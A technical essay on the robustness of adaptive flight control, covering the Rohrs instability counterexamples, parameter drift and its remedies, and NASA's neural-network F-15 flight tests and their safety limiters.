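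This plant is easy to control with fixed gains. At k_y = −1, the feedback gain can grow by a factor of 17 before the loop becomes unstable, far more than the usual gain margin.

With any fixed k_y, the loop has the characteristic equation

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 − 458k_y = 0

When s = jω, the first and third terms add up to j(259ω − ω³), which is zero at ω = √259, or 16.1 radians per second (about 2.6 cycles per second). This frequency is the same for every gain because the expression does not contain k_y. As long as k_y is above −17.03, the other terms add up to a negative number at that frequency, so the controlled plant delays the wave by exactly 180 degrees. At k_y = −17.03 they also add up to zero, and the loop is on the edge of instability.

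### The infinite-gain operator

Rohrs and colleagues traced the failures to what they call an infinite-gain operator inside the adaptive law. An operator is a rule that turns one signal into another. Its gain is the largest possible ratio of the output's size to the input's size, over any length of time. Leaving aside its sign and starting value, the operator that turns the tracking error into a control signal is

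G[e](t) = w(t) ∫₀ᵗ w(τ) e(τ) dτ

where w is the signal that the adapted gain multiplies, here y or r. The adaptive law multiplies the error by w and adds up the result over all the time since the controller started. The control law then multiplies that total by w again.

Suppose w contains a wave c sin ω₀t and the error is a wave at the same frequency, a sin ω₀t. Their product has an average of ac/2, so the integral grows steadily as act/2, and the output contains a wave of amplitude ac²t/2. The input still has amplitude a, so the ratio of output to input, c²t/2, grows without limit. If the two waves are out of step by an angle φ, the growth is multiplied by cos φ, and it disappears only when they are a quarter of a cycle apart. The integral does not decay, so even a weak correlation between w and e builds up.

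A loop can be stable even if it contains an operator with infinite gain. The controllers in the proofs contained the same operator, and their loops were stable because the other half of the loop never delayed a wave by more than 90 degrees. The two fast lags push the delay past 90 degrees, and at the initial gains this happens at only 4.1 radians per second.

### Instability at 16.1 radians per second

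The first run used the command 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t. The sine wave appears in the command, the output and the tracking error, so the operator's gain at that frequency grows with time. Because the delay is 180 degrees, each trip around the loop reinforces the wave. At the initial gains, the controlled plant passes only about 6% of a wave at 16.1 radians per second, so the adaptation has to amplify the wave by a factor of about 16 before it sustains itself. In the simulation, the output and the gains grew linearly until the wave could sustain itself, then diverged, all within a 20-second run. The gains were still well inside the range that is safe when they are held fixed.

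The second run used 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t. The wave was slightly larger, but the system showed no instability. The delay at 8 radians per second is 133 degrees. That breaks the proof's assumption, so stability is no longer guaranteed, but the delay is too small for the loop to reinforce the wave.

Rohrs and colleagues accept that a pilot is unlikely to command a large wave at 2.6 cycles per second, and that a designer can filter the commands. But the same instability appeared when the command was a constant 2 and the measured output contained a disturbance of 0.5 sin 16.1t, which a designer does not choose.

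Rohrs and colleagues also considered filters elsewhere in the loop, which other researchers had suggested as a remedy. Rohrs's 1982 thesis, *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, examines four continuous-time and three discrete-time classes of algorithm and tests two such filters. According to Rohrs and colleagues, a filter on the plant's output leaves the basic problem unchanged, and a filter on the tracking error only lowers the dangerous frequency.

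### Drift at any frequency

The second mechanism does not need a special frequency. A disturbance in the measured output appears in both y and the tracking error e, so the product ey contains the square of the part of the disturbance that the feedback has not removed. This square is never negative, so its average is positive and the gain drifts in one direction.

With a constant command of 2 and the disturbance 0.5 sin 8t, the output seemed to settle into a small, steady oscillation while k_y drifted away. The loop became unstable after several hundred seconds, compared with little more than a minute for the disturbance at frequency 16.1. With a command of zero and a constant disturbance of 3, the output again settled for a long time, with a steady error, before the loop became unstable, even though the controller only had to hold a simple, stable plant near zero.

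The second of these runs is simple enough to check by hand. Once the output has settled, y is 3/(1 − 2k_y), so k_y changes at a rate of −9/(1 − 2k_y)² and reaches −17.03 after about 800 seconds. The published plot covers 1,120 seconds. Rohrs and colleagues report that, in general, the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output.

That rule casts doubt on the first published version of the results. In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) reported instability from disturbances of a few millionths, including a constant 0.000003, and remarked on how tiny they were. A constant disturbance of 0.000003 should take a million million times longer to cause instability than one of 3, or about 25 million years. In the 1983 version, Rohrs and colleagues thank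 Bernie Cyr and Petar Kokotović for pointing out errors in the earlier simulations, and their new simulations use disturbances tens of thousands to a million times larger.

The correction did not affect the mechanism. Rohrs and colleagues still maintain that the gains will drift to instability under any disturbance, however small, that lasts long enough. How long that takes matters to an engineer, and it depends on the unmodeled dynamics as well as the disturbance. In another run, they replaced the fast factor with a less damped one, 100/(s² + 8s + 100), and cut the disturbance to 0.1 sin 8t. The gain drifted more slowly, but the limit on k_y was now about −4.4, so the system failed after roughly the same time as before.

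### Twenty minutes of calm

Drift is easiest to follow in an aircraft with one adapted gain. Take an aircraft whose roll rate x grows when left alone, let the pilot command nothing, and add a steady disturbance d:

x' = x − kx + d
k' = x²

This is the standard adaptive law with a reference model at rest. If the gain changes slowly, the roll rate is always close to the value at which x' is zero, d/(k − 1). Substituting this into the adaptive law gives k' = d²/(k − 1)². Multiplying both sides by 3(k − 1)² makes the left side the rate of change of (k − 1)³, so

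(k − 1)³ = (k0 − 1)³ + 3d²t

where k0 is the initial gain. The gain never stops growing, though it grows ever more slowly. Mareels, Van Gils and colleagues (1999), in *Asymptotic Dynamics in Adaptive Gain Control*, study a family of loops that includes this one. They find that any constant offset sends the gain to infinity while the output goes to zero, and that integral action, the usual cure for a constant offset, does not remove the problem.

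In these equations an infinite gain does no harm, because a first-order loop remains stable however high the gain is. A real aircraft has actuators. Suppose the designer has left out two actuator lags of a tenth of a second each. For a fixed k, the characteristic equation becomes

0.01s³ + 0.19s² + 0.8s + k − 1 = 0

and the loop is stable only if 0.19 × 0.8 is greater than 0.01(k − 1), which means k below 16.2.

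If k starts at 3 and d is 1, the gain reaches 16.2 after about 1,170 seconds. If d is 0.5, it takes four times as long, about 4,670 seconds. Throughout that time the output looks calm and even improves. With d at 1, the roll rate starts near 0.5, falls to about 0.17 after one minute and 0.08 after ten, and is about 0.07 just before the loop becomes unstable. An engineer judging the controller by its tracking error would conclude that it was still learning.

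Once k passes 16.2, the aircraft begins to rock at about 1.4 cycles per second. The adaptive law makes this worse, despite the proof behind it, because it treats the oscillation as tracking error and raises the gain faster as the oscillation grows. The older MH-96 had its faults, but it correctly lowered its gain when it detected an oscillation.

### Åström's reply

The *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* published the final version of the paper by Rohrs and colleagues in September 1985, with a commentary by Karl Johan Åström. Åström welcomed the paper and thanked Rohrs for challenging "the adaptive establishment". But he did not think infinite gain was the whole problem. He thought the commands were at fault because they did not contain enough information to determine the gains.

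Rohrs's controller adjusted two gains under a constant command, as in Lavretsky's example. Its steady output is correct whenever k_y and k_r add up to 0.5. The ideal gains, −1 and 1.5, do, but so do −17.03 and 17.53, which put the loop on the edge of instability. A disturbance can therefore push the gains along the line between the two pairs. Åström supported this account with analysis and simulation in earlier papers, including *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984).

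With a sine wave as the command, the line shrinks to a point that moves with the frequency. At 1 radian per second, the plant matches the model exactly when k_y is −1.26 and k_r is 1.69, which is close to the ideal pair. At 8 radians per second, the matching gains are −5.11 and 1.28, still far from the stability limit. As the frequency approaches 16.1, they approach −17.03 and 0, so a controller that matched the model there would be at the edge of instability. Åström concluded that unmodeled dynamics would cause no difficulty if the command contained a wave of low enough frequency and large enough amplitude to outweigh the noise.

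Åström acknowledged that a designer may not be able to choose the command. In that case, he suggested, the controller should monitor how informative its signals are, and either add a test signal or stop adapting when they are not informative enough. He saw such schemes as applying the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data," and several practical adaptive systems already did something similar.

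Rohrs and colleagues had already answered part of this argument in their introduction. They agreed that enough excitation makes the ideal adaptive system exponentially stable, so that it can tolerate some modeling error and disturbance, but they warned that the tolerable amount might be extremely small. They also noted that the inputs that destabilized their system met the usual tests of excitation. The command 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t is rich enough to determine two gains, yet the system failed. The excitation has to be at low frequencies, where the model is accurate, and strong enough to overcome the destabilizing effects. They wrote that engineers should view excitation as one side of a delicate tradeoff, not as a "panacea".

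Other theorists reached similar conclusions. In *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) prove that the gains can drift even with persistent excitation and very slow adaptation if too much of the signal's energy lies at the wrong frequencies. *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* (1984) distinguishes five types of instability, one of which is parameter drift.

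Åström's explanation of the drift seems better than the one based on infinite gain, because it predicts where the gains will go and which commands will hold them in place. It is less useful as a remedy for flight control, because cruising flight supplies little excitation and passengers would dislike a test signal large enough to overcome the disturbances. Switching off adaptation is more practical, but the controller then has to detect when its data are bad. Annaswamy and Fradkov divide the field's responses into two broad groups. Some researchers kept the adaptive law and relied on commands that supplied enough excitation, and others changed the law.

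### Slow sampling and safety nets

Adaptive controllers had worked in industry, which was puzzling if these instabilities were so easy to produce. Rohrs and Stein joined Åström to explain it in *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (1985), which showed that an adaptive controller can be robust if it samples the plant at a frequency below the one where the model becomes unreliable. Most of the successful applications, perhaps all, sampled relatively slowly. In Rohrs's plant, the fast lags settle in about half a second, so they would hardly affect a controller that acted less often than that. This works only when slow control is acceptable, which it may not be for an aircraft that diverges or oscillates within a second or two.

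Rohrs's plant became a standard test for new designs. For example, *Robust Sampled-Data Adaptive Control of the Rohrs Counterexamples* reports a digital adaptive controller that stabilizes it and follows a sinusoidal command. Success on this plant shows that a design can handle these lags, but it is little evidence that the design can handle others.

Ramadan, Toler and Anitescu (2025), in *Floodgates up to contain the DeePC and limit extrapolation*, make a similar argument against data-enabled predictive control, which plans its actions directly from recorded inputs and outputs and assumes that the plant is linear. They simulated a plant with a nonlinearity that was too small to matter in the recorded data, which covered 200 time steps under a simple controller. When the standard algorithm took over, it drove the plant into regions where the nonlinearity was large, and the system became unstable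 in all 100 repetitions. They propose adding a penalty for moving far from the recorded data, though this slows exploration.

Rohrs and colleagues later softened their judgment. In 1982 they wrote that the existing algorithms could not be "serious practical alternatives" to other control methods unless someone fixed how the algorithms reacted to disturbances. By 1985 they allowed that engineers might consider the algorithms where something else, such as a switch to a known stable backup controller or other "safety nets", could guarantee stability. They did not specify which safety nets would be adequate, and they called for a deeper understanding of the problem.

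The one-gain aircraft shows why the choice is difficult. An alarm on the tracking error would give no warning, since the error keeps shrinking until the loop becomes unstable. An alarm on the gain would work better. If it switched the controller to a fixed-gain backup when k reached 8, the switch would happen after about 112 seconds, with the gain at about half its stability limit. But to choose 8, the designer has to know that the limit is near 16, and that limit depends on the two lags missing from the model.

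## Changes to the adaptive law after Rohrs

During the 1980s theorists changed the adaptive laws so that the gain would stop drifting by itself, but most of these changes still require knowing roughly where the loop becomes unstable or how large the disturbances are. The one-gain aircraft shows how they work. As before, it obeys x' = x − kx + d with the standard law k' = x², and it is stable only while k is between 1 and 16.2.

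### Dead zones, projection and normalization

A dead zone stops adaptation when the error is small enough to be noise. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, describes a version that adapts only to the part of the error beyond a threshold x0. For the one-gain aircraft this gives

k' = x(x − x0) if x is above x0
k' = x(x + x0) if x is below −x0
k' = 0 otherwise

If the disturbance d is 1 and the threshold x0 is 0.1, the gain rises toward 11, at which point the roll rate has fallen to 0.1 and adaptation stops. When the disturbance ends, the gain stays where it is. But the controller never corrects an error smaller than x0. The threshold also has to suit the disturbance. If x0 were 0.05, the gain would rise toward 21 and the loop would become unstable before the gain got there.

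Projection keeps the parameters inside a set that the designer fixes in advance. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues (2011), in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, use a version that slows adaptation smoothly near the edge of the set. If the designer wants the gain to slow down at 8 and stop by 9, the law above 8 becomes

k' = (1 − f)x², with f = (k² − 64)/17

so that f rises from 0 to 1 as k goes from 8 to 9. No disturbance can push the gain past 9, but if the aircraft needs a gain of 12, the controller can never reach it.

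Sanei and French, in *A Comparison Between Two Robust Adaptive Controllers*, compare the worst-case performance of the two methods, measured by the size of the error, the control and the control's rate of change. They find that the dead zone performs better if the designer knows a bound on the disturbance and has to allow for a wide enough range of parameters.

Normalization addresses a different problem, which is that large signals make the controller adapt too fast. It divides the adaptation rate by a measure of signal size:

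k' = g(x − xm)x/(1 + x²)

In the earlier example with a steady commanded roll rate X, the loop became unstable above about 4.2 degrees per second, where 2X² exceeds 36. Normalization replaces 2X² with 2X²/(1 + X²), which is always less than 2, so the loop is stable at every steady roll rate. But the controller then adapts slowly when the aircraft is furthest from normal flight, and at 10 degrees per second it adapts 101 times slower than without normalization. Normalization does little to prevent drift, which happens while the signals are small, so designers combine it with another method. *Adaptive Output Feedback MPC with Guaranteed Stability and Robustness* (2025), for example, pairs it with projection.

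### Leakage and bursting

Leakage, or sigma-modification, makes the gain decay toward zero unless the error keeps it up. With a leak of 1% per second, the law is

k' = x² − 0.01k

If d is 1, the roll rate settles at 1/(k − 1), and the gain settles where k(k − 1)² = 100. The gain is then about 5.3, well inside the stable range. With this leak rate, the system stays stable under any steady disturbance up to about 6.1.

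With no disturbance, the result is worse than under the standard law. The roll rate should go to zero, but if it does, nothing offsets the leak, and the gain decays until it falls below 1 and the aircraft begins to diverge. The system can settle only with k at 1 and x at 0.1 or −0.1, so the aircraft ends up rolling slowly.

Leakage can first cause bursting, in which long calm periods alternate with sudden large errors. Suppose a disturbance of 1 lasts long enough for the gain to settle at 5.3, with a roll rate of 0.23, and then stops. The gain leaks down to 1 in 167 seconds, while the aircraft looks calm. If noise has kept the roll rate at about 0.001, the roll rate then grows to a peak of about 0.3 some 38 seconds later, which is more than the disturbance produced. The error drives the gain back above 1, the roll rate falls sharply, and the leak starts again.

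A burst is too quick for the leak to have much effect during it, so x² + (k − 1)² stays nearly constant. The peak roll rate is therefore about equal to how far the gain had fallen below 1 before the burst. In quieter air, the gain falls for longer before a burst starts, so the peak is higher. With no noise, the calm would last almost nine minutes and the peak would be 0.97.

Hsu and Costa (1987), in *Bursting phenomena in continuous-time adaptive systems with a σ-modification*, showed that leakage alone can cause bursts. Rey, Bitmead and Johnson (1991), in *The dynamics of bursting in simple adaptive feedback systems with leakage*, found bursts in adaptive controllers, echo cancellers and signal predictors when the input was not persistently exciting.

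One remedy is to let the gain leak toward a prior guess instead of zero, as *Estimated optimality and robustness of nonlinear adaptive control systems under bounded disturbances* (2025) does. With a guess of 5, the law becomes k' = x² − 0.01(k − 5), and the gain settles at 7.4 when d is 1 and returns to 5 afterward without bursting. The bursts recur with a guess of 0.5, so the guess must be a gain that stabilizes the aircraft.

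Another remedy, e-modification, makes the leak proportional to the error:

k' = x² − 0.01|x|k

With d at 1, the gain settles near 10.5 and stays there after the disturbance ends, because the leak disappears when the error does. A steady disturbance of 0.01 would still bring the gain down to 1.6, but it would take roughly a day.

Bursting can occur without leakage. In *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, Åström gives an example with a normalized law and a plant containing a constant the designer left out. The controller has a steady state where the output is exactly right, but if the constant is too large, that state is unstable and the output repeatedly makes large excursions.

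Tsakalis proved that bursting is hard to avoid for any estimator that would find the true parameters when the signals are exciting and undisturbed. While the signals are small, a tiny disturbance can move the estimates to any point in the allowed set. When the signals grow, the error is about the size of the signal times the distance between the estimates and the true values. The size of the worst burst therefore depends on the size of the allowed set and hardly at all on that of the disturbance.

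Tsakalis's simulation applied small commands and a disturbance that imitated feedback for 85 seconds. This moved the gains to values that made the loop unstable, even though projection kept them inside the allowed set, and the next large command produced a burst. A dead zone greatly reduced the bursts but left a tracking error that peaked near 2 for a command of size 1. The best results came from using the measurements to shrink the allowed set during operation. These remedies apply to a plant with constant parameters. If the parameters change slowly, as an aircraft's do when it burns fuel or changes speed, a dead zone no longer guarantees a small error.

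### From convergence to boundedness

The original theorems guaranteed that the tracking error would go to zero. The new ones guarantee only that the error and the gains stay bounded. The Lyapunov proof for one gain shows why. With a disturbance d and a leak rate σ, the adaptive law is k' = gex − σk, and the same V as before now satisfies

V' ≤ −me²/2 − σ(k − k*)²/(2g) + d²/(2m) + σk*²/(2g)

The first two terms grow with the errors, and the last two have fixed upper limits. If either error is large enough, V must fall, so the errors end up in a region whose size depends on the disturbance and on the ideal gain k*. The last term remains even when d is zero, so the error need not vanish even then.

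This argument needs the disturbance to be bounded in advance. Unmodeled dynamics break that condition, because their effect grows with the control signal. *Robust Redesign of Adaptive Control* (1984) could therefore guarantee good behavior only from a limited set of starting states. Matsutani and colleagues removed the restriction on the plant's starting state for linear plants whose states are all measurable. Projection bounds the gains whatever the error does, so the proof can treat the loop as a linear system with changing coefficients. The signals stay bounded if

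4 β_m β_η θ_max λ_max < 1

Here θ_max is the largest feedback gain that projection allows, and λ_max is the largest possible control effectiveness. β_m is the strength of the control input divided by twice the reference model's slowest decay rate, and β_η is the same ratio for the unmodeled dynamics. Doubling θ_max halves the largest β_η for which the proof holds.

The theorem is less useful for an unstable aircraft. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that their result for time delays essentially requires the plant to be stable without control. They do not test the Rohrs plant, and their equations do not cover it. They assume that the control reaches the plant directly, with the unmodeled part added on top, but in the Rohrs plant the whole command has to pass through the fast lags.

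Later work by the same group, *Computable Delay Margins for Adaptive Systems With State Variables Accessible* (Hussain, Yildiz and colleagues, 2017), shows how to calculate a delay margin before flight. *Robust Adaptive Control w/ applications in flight control* (Hussain, 2019) reports that the new method raises the guaranteed margin for one second-order plant from about 4 milliseconds to 245. In simulation, the loop stayed bounded with a delay of 241.7 milliseconds and diverged beyond 245, so the calculated margin was almost exact. The margin for an unstable version of the plant was 230 milliseconds.

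Hussain also added Rohrs's fast lags to a second-order plant. The gains settled and the tracking error died away when the commands were sine waves at frequencies well below the dangerous 16.1 radians per second. This agrees with Åström's view that slow, strong excitation keeps the gains from drifting.

### Optimal control modification

Nhan Nguyen, a NASA researcher, proposed a leak proportional to the square of the signal. For the one-gain aircraft it can take the form

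k' = x² − νx²k = x²(1 − νk)

where the designer chooses ν. Any persistent disturbance now sends the gain to 1/ν, whatever the disturbance's size, and when x is zero the leak stops. The designer is in effect choosing where the gain will drift to, and has to choose ν between about 0.062 and 1 to keep that gain inside the stable range.

In *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, Nguyen applies this modification to the Rohrs plant. As adaptation becomes infinitely fast, the control approaches

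u = 2(ym − y)/ν

where y is the plant's output and ym is the model's. This is ordinary feedback with a fixed gain of 2/ν, so engineers can calculate its margins. The loop is stable if ν is above 0.117, which is the old gain limit of 17.03 in another form. At 0.426 the phase margin is 45 degrees, but the output settles about 10% below a steady command. Leakage and e-modification can stabilize the plant too, although Nguyen says that designers have to find their settings by trial and error.

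The result is less impressive than it appears, because the modified controller succeeds by becoming a fixed-gain controller, and the Rohrs plant was always easy to control with fixed gains. To calculate 0.117, Nguyen also used the full equations of the plant, including the two fast lags that Rohrs's imagined designer did not know about.

The trade-off is clearer in a second example, an unstable first-order plant. A delay of 0.002 seconds destabilized the standard law with fast adaptation, while the modified law with ν at 0.2 could tolerate 0.28 seconds. But the modified law's steady output was 50% too high, whereas e-modification came within 0.2% of the same command. When Nguyen doubled the command, the modified law's steady output exactly doubled, while the oscillations under e-modification changed in frequency and size. Certifiers may well prefer a predictable response, but a 50% error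 is a serious drawback.

### Knowing the bounds without knowing the aircraft

A designer who uses these methods has to choose a disturbance bound, a set of allowed gains or a leak rate. The right choice depends on the aircraft, and engineers who knew the aircraft well enough to make it might not need adaptation.

A range is easier to know than an exact value, though. For the one-gain aircraft, any cap between 1 and 16.2 prevents instability, so a designer who aimed for 4 could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction and still prevent it. For an intact aircraft, wind-tunnel tests and simulations can often give a more accurate estimate than that.

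But a fixed gain of 4 would also stabilize this aircraft. The case for adaptation is stronger when damage can change the control effectiveness λ, so that x' = x − λkx + d and λk has to stay between 1 and 16.2. If λ can fall from 1 to a twentieth, the damaged aircraft needs a gain above 20, which would make the intact one unstable. A cap on the gain has to be above 20 to allow the gain that the damaged aircraft needs, but then the gain can also drift high enough to destabilize the intact aircraft. In this example, if one cap is safe and sufficient for every λ, a fixed gain equal to that cap is also stable for every λ.

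Hussain's criterion similarly requires the loop to be stable when the main gain is at its bound. Her thesis adds that choosing this bound requires knowledge of the unmodeled dynamics. The objection therefore seems largely right about stability. Adaptation can still improve performance, because an aircraft tracks commands more closely with gains that suit it than with one compromise gain.

In *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, Rosa, Shamma and colleagues try to avoid the need for bounds by judging controllers on their results. They ran Rohrs's adaptive law with gains limited to ±50, a range that includes many unstable settings. A supervisor rejected any setting that failed to keep the plant's signals under control during a trial period, and found a stable one after two switches. The method needs no disturbance bound, but at least one setting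 on its list must work. Rosa and colleagues warn that a fast instability can have unacceptable effects before the supervisor reacts, which is a serious limitation in an aircraft.

### Removing the bounds

Work from 2025 removes some of the bounds altogether. Karafyllis and Krstic (2025), in *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients*, combine a dead zone with a single adapted gain and a control that becomes disproportionately stronger as the state grows. The adapted quantity z follows

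z' = Γ exp(−z) max(V − ε, 0)

where V measures the size of the plant's state, Γ sets the speed of adaptation and ε is the size the designer will accept. The designer needs no bound on the disturbance or the unknown parameters, only the direction in which each control acts. The theorem guarantees that V ends up no larger than ε and that z stops growing. A book on the method, *Robust adaptive control*, applies it to wing rock, a rolling oscillation.

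The final value of z is finite but depends on the unknown disturbance, so the designer cannot tell in advance how high the gain will go. The theorem also assumes the matching condition, which means the control could cancel every unknown effect directly if the designer knew what it was. *Partial-State DADS Control for Matched Unmodeled Dynamics* (2025) extends the method to unmodeled dynamics of any strength, but still requires this condition. An actuator lag violates the condition because the control must pass through the lag before it can cancel anything. For the one-gain aircraft, a rule that raises the gain until the error is small will still push the gain past 16.2 if the disturbance is large enough.

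Other recent theorems keep some limits and guarantee better performance within them. *Adaptive Control with Set-Point Tracking and Linear-like Closed-loop Behavior* (Shahab, 2025) proves that the effect of a disturbance stays proportional to its size, and that tracking becomes exact if the disturbance is constant.

*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) covers nonlinear plants with random noise, including cases where the controller's model is a neural network with bounded weights. The difference between the network and the real plant counts as unmodeled dynamics and may grow with the signals at a rate of at most δ. If δ is below a threshold δ0, the plant stays stable, and the extra long-run cost shrinks to zero as δ does. The threshold depends on bounds for the model and the noise. A designer still has to show that the growth rate of the network's error is below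 the threshold wherever the aircraft might fly.

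## NASA's neural-network F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project flew neural-network controllers on a modified F-15 fighter, tail number 837, between 1999 and the late 2000s. The aim was to help pilots keep control after a control surface jammed or the aircraft was seriously damaged, with less need for exceptional skill or luck. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues note in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that pilots who had landed severely damaged aircraft were usually both very skilled and very lucky.

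Number 837 was a heavily modified preproduction F-15B. Its canards, small wings ahead of the main wings, were made from F-18 tail surfaces and tilted automatically with the angle of attack. The aircraft was unstable when the canards were fixed. The left and right stabilators, the two halves of the horizontal tail, moved together to control pitch and in opposite directions to help the ailerons control roll. Four parallel computer channels controlled the surfaces, with no mechanical connection to the stick.

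### Estimates and stored corrections

The first-generation controller used the aircraft's stability and control derivatives, which are coefficients like L_p and L_δ in the roll equation. A neural network trained beforehand on wind-tunnel data supplied them. In flight, the network acted as a compact lookup table, indexed by Mach number, angle of attack, sideslip and surface positions. The controller kept recomputing its feedback gains from these derivatives.

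Two other components did the learning. An estimator calculated the derivatives from the aircraft's measured response. For each flight condition, a second network, which could add nodes, stored the differences between those estimates and the pre-trained values, so it could supply the same correction when the aircraft returned to that condition. NASA's 2002 fact sheet *Intelligent Flight Control System* calls this design direct adaptation. *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, by the project's chief engineer, Bosworth, calls it indirect, which fits the usual meaning because the gains come from estimates.

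The system flew 15 times in 1999. FlightGlobal reported that the computer could "relearn" to fly the aircraft six times a second, but according to NASA these flights tested only the parts that did not learn. Pilots noticed some overshoot in pitch. Williams-Hayes (2004), in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*, traces this to a mistake in the training data, which described the aircraft as having square engine nozzles when it now had round ones. Nobody noticed the mistake until the flights were over. When the project restarted in 2001, the team deliberately left it in to test whether the learning components would detect it.

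In a 2003 flight test, an automatic 15-second maneuver moved the control surfaces at different frequencies to supply the excitation that ordinary flying lacks. The aircraft recorded the learned corrections and sent them to the ground, but did not pass them to the controller. In two such maneuvers, the estimator corrected the coefficient that relates pitching moment to angle of attack by 0.0025 and 0.0024, each more than half the pre-trained value. Its corrections to the matching coefficient for vertical force were less consistent, at 0.0017 and 0.0030. The engineers had reduced the number of derivatives it estimated from 26 to 13 because pilots' inputs moved several surfaces together and the estimator could not separate their effects.

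When Williams-Hayes gave the corrected pitch values to the controller in simulation, the predicted handling improved from Level 2 to Level 1, the best of the standard grades. This is good evidence that the estimator had found the error, but weaker evidence about adaptive control, because the simulation used constant corrections. In a working adaptive system, the estimates would change the gains, and the gains would affect the next measurements.

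### Correcting the commands directly

The second generation, whose flight tests began in early 2006, did without estimates. It was built around dynamic inversion, which means solving the equations of motion backwards. In roll, a reference model turned the pilot's stick movement into a desired acceleration a. In simplified form, the computer then set the control deflection to

δ = (a − L_p p)/L_δ

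using values of L_p and L_δ from a simple onboard model. If those values are right, the aircraft accelerates at exactly a. If damage halves the control effectiveness, the acceleration becomes a/2 + L_p p/2. The controller could restore it by asking for an extra a − L_p p, which is a weighted sum of the desired acceleration and the roll rate.

The network's job was to find such weights from the tracking error. For an input b with weight w, the adaptive law was

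w' = −g(zb + λ|z|w)

where z is a signal computed from the tracking error, g is the speed of adaptation and λ sets the strength of the e-modification. Otherwise this is the familiar law for one gain. *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems* classes the design as direct adaptation.

The network was a sigma-pi network, a type that normally multiplies its inputs together before weighting them. The engineers left out these products to limit the number of weights and make each one's effect easier to analyze. That left a weighted sum of the inputs, with seven weights in pitch, six in roll and ten in yaw. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) notes that changing the main weights is mathematically equivalent to changing the controller's gains. The network was much closer to the adaptive laws of the 1980s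 than to a modern deep network.

The weights had fixed limits and dead zones. To size the dead zones, engineers flew moderately aggressive maneuvers in a simulator with a healthy aircraft and added 20% to the errors they saw. A Lyapunov proof showed that the tracking error and the weights would stay bounded. Such proofs usually treat the pilot's commands as given, but a real pilot reacts to what the aircraft does.

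Adaptation could not fix every weakness in the basic design. The first version used dynamic inversion in yaw as well, and it coupled the axes badly after a one-sided failure. Bomben and colleagues report that engaging the network did not improve the coupling. The team found they had to replace the yaw part with a conventional controller to get acceptable handling.

### Making it safe to fly

The network ran on a "single-string" research computer, with no duplicate to check it or take over. Larson, Burken and colleagues say in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that this kept the hardware and software simple but added risk. The main danger was a hardover, a sudden and sustained command that drives a control surface to its limit. The network's output therefore went through safety limits in the four-channel flight computers, which could disconnect the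 network and return to conventional control laws. The pilot could also disengage the network in three ways.

One monitor disconnected the network whenever the aircraft left a set range of conditions. In the tighter of two settings, the angle of attack had to stay between −4 and 12 degrees, the sideslip within 5 degrees, and the normal acceleration between −1 and 2.1 g. The wider setting allowed up to 5 g for maneuvering. This monitor was too slow. In a simulated pitch hardover, it disconnected the network at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, it never triggered. The pilots had asked that no disengagement change the acceleration by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways.

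The engineers then added what they called a floating limiter. It puts a window around the network's command and lets the command move at full speed inside it. The window slowly follows the command. A command that keeps moving in one direction reaches the edge, where the limiter slows it and stops the learning. If the command stays there for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the system disconnects the network. The limiter allows small rapid corrections and large slow changes of trim but blocks a hardover. In the simulated pitch hardover, it reduced the peak from about 10.5 g to 2.3 g.

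Unlike the adaptation itself, the safety limiter needed information about the damage, a weakness that would matter on an operational aircraft. Engineers wanted the limiter tight before a failure, looser for the three seconds after it, and different again once the aircraft had settled. They also chose the drift speed to suit the type and size of the failure, and in pitch the fastest setting was 90 times the slowest. They could do this on the test aircraft because the flight computer itself inserted the failure.

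Unusual combinations of surface positions could also overload the structure. With the left stabilator 4 degrees from trim, the right one had to move 3 degrees the other way, and each aileron moved more than 5.5 degrees to stop the roll. For the second-generation flights, NASA flew only maneuvers whose worst predicted load was within 70% of the design limit, and it later raised that threshold to 80%. For the later flights, engineers checked a maneuver by simulating it repeatedly, shifting the hardover by half a second each time. In one case, the load on the forward fuselage exceeded 200% of the limit without the floating limiter and stayed well below 80% with it. Bomben and colleagues had hoped to run the loads model on board as another monitor, but it needed too much memory, and they later concluded that it would not have been accurate enough.

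The flights stayed between 15,000 and 35,000 feet and below Mach 0.95. The original plan included supersonic flight, but the team dropped it because of design difficulties and limited resources. The cockpit menus allowed about 450 test configurations, and the team tested a small subset of them. Engaging the network with a failure could take 14 switch and button actions. Control room staff cleared each selection in advance and confirmed it from telemetry afterward.

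According to Bosworth's slides, turbulence and sensor noise did not harm the learning, and the only safety disengagements followed very aggressive pilot inputs. These precautions worked well for an experiment. But the conventional control laws were a safe fallback because the aircraft was undamaged. They might be inadequate on a damaged one.

### A frozen stabilator

To simulate a jammed surface, the flight computer held the left stabilator at its trim position, or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. A pitch command then produced half the usual pitching moment and a strong roll. Without adaptation, moving the stick forward or back produced more roll rate than pitch rate.

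Simulations had been encouraging. In *Adaptive Control Using Neural Network Augmentation for a Modified F-15 Aircraft*, Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues (2006) simulated a right stabilator frozen 4 degrees from trim and applied scripted stick movements. A roll command disturbed the normal acceleration about 40% less with the network active than without it. In the flights, NASA aimed to improve handling by one whole level, a target linked to a milestone reported to Congress.

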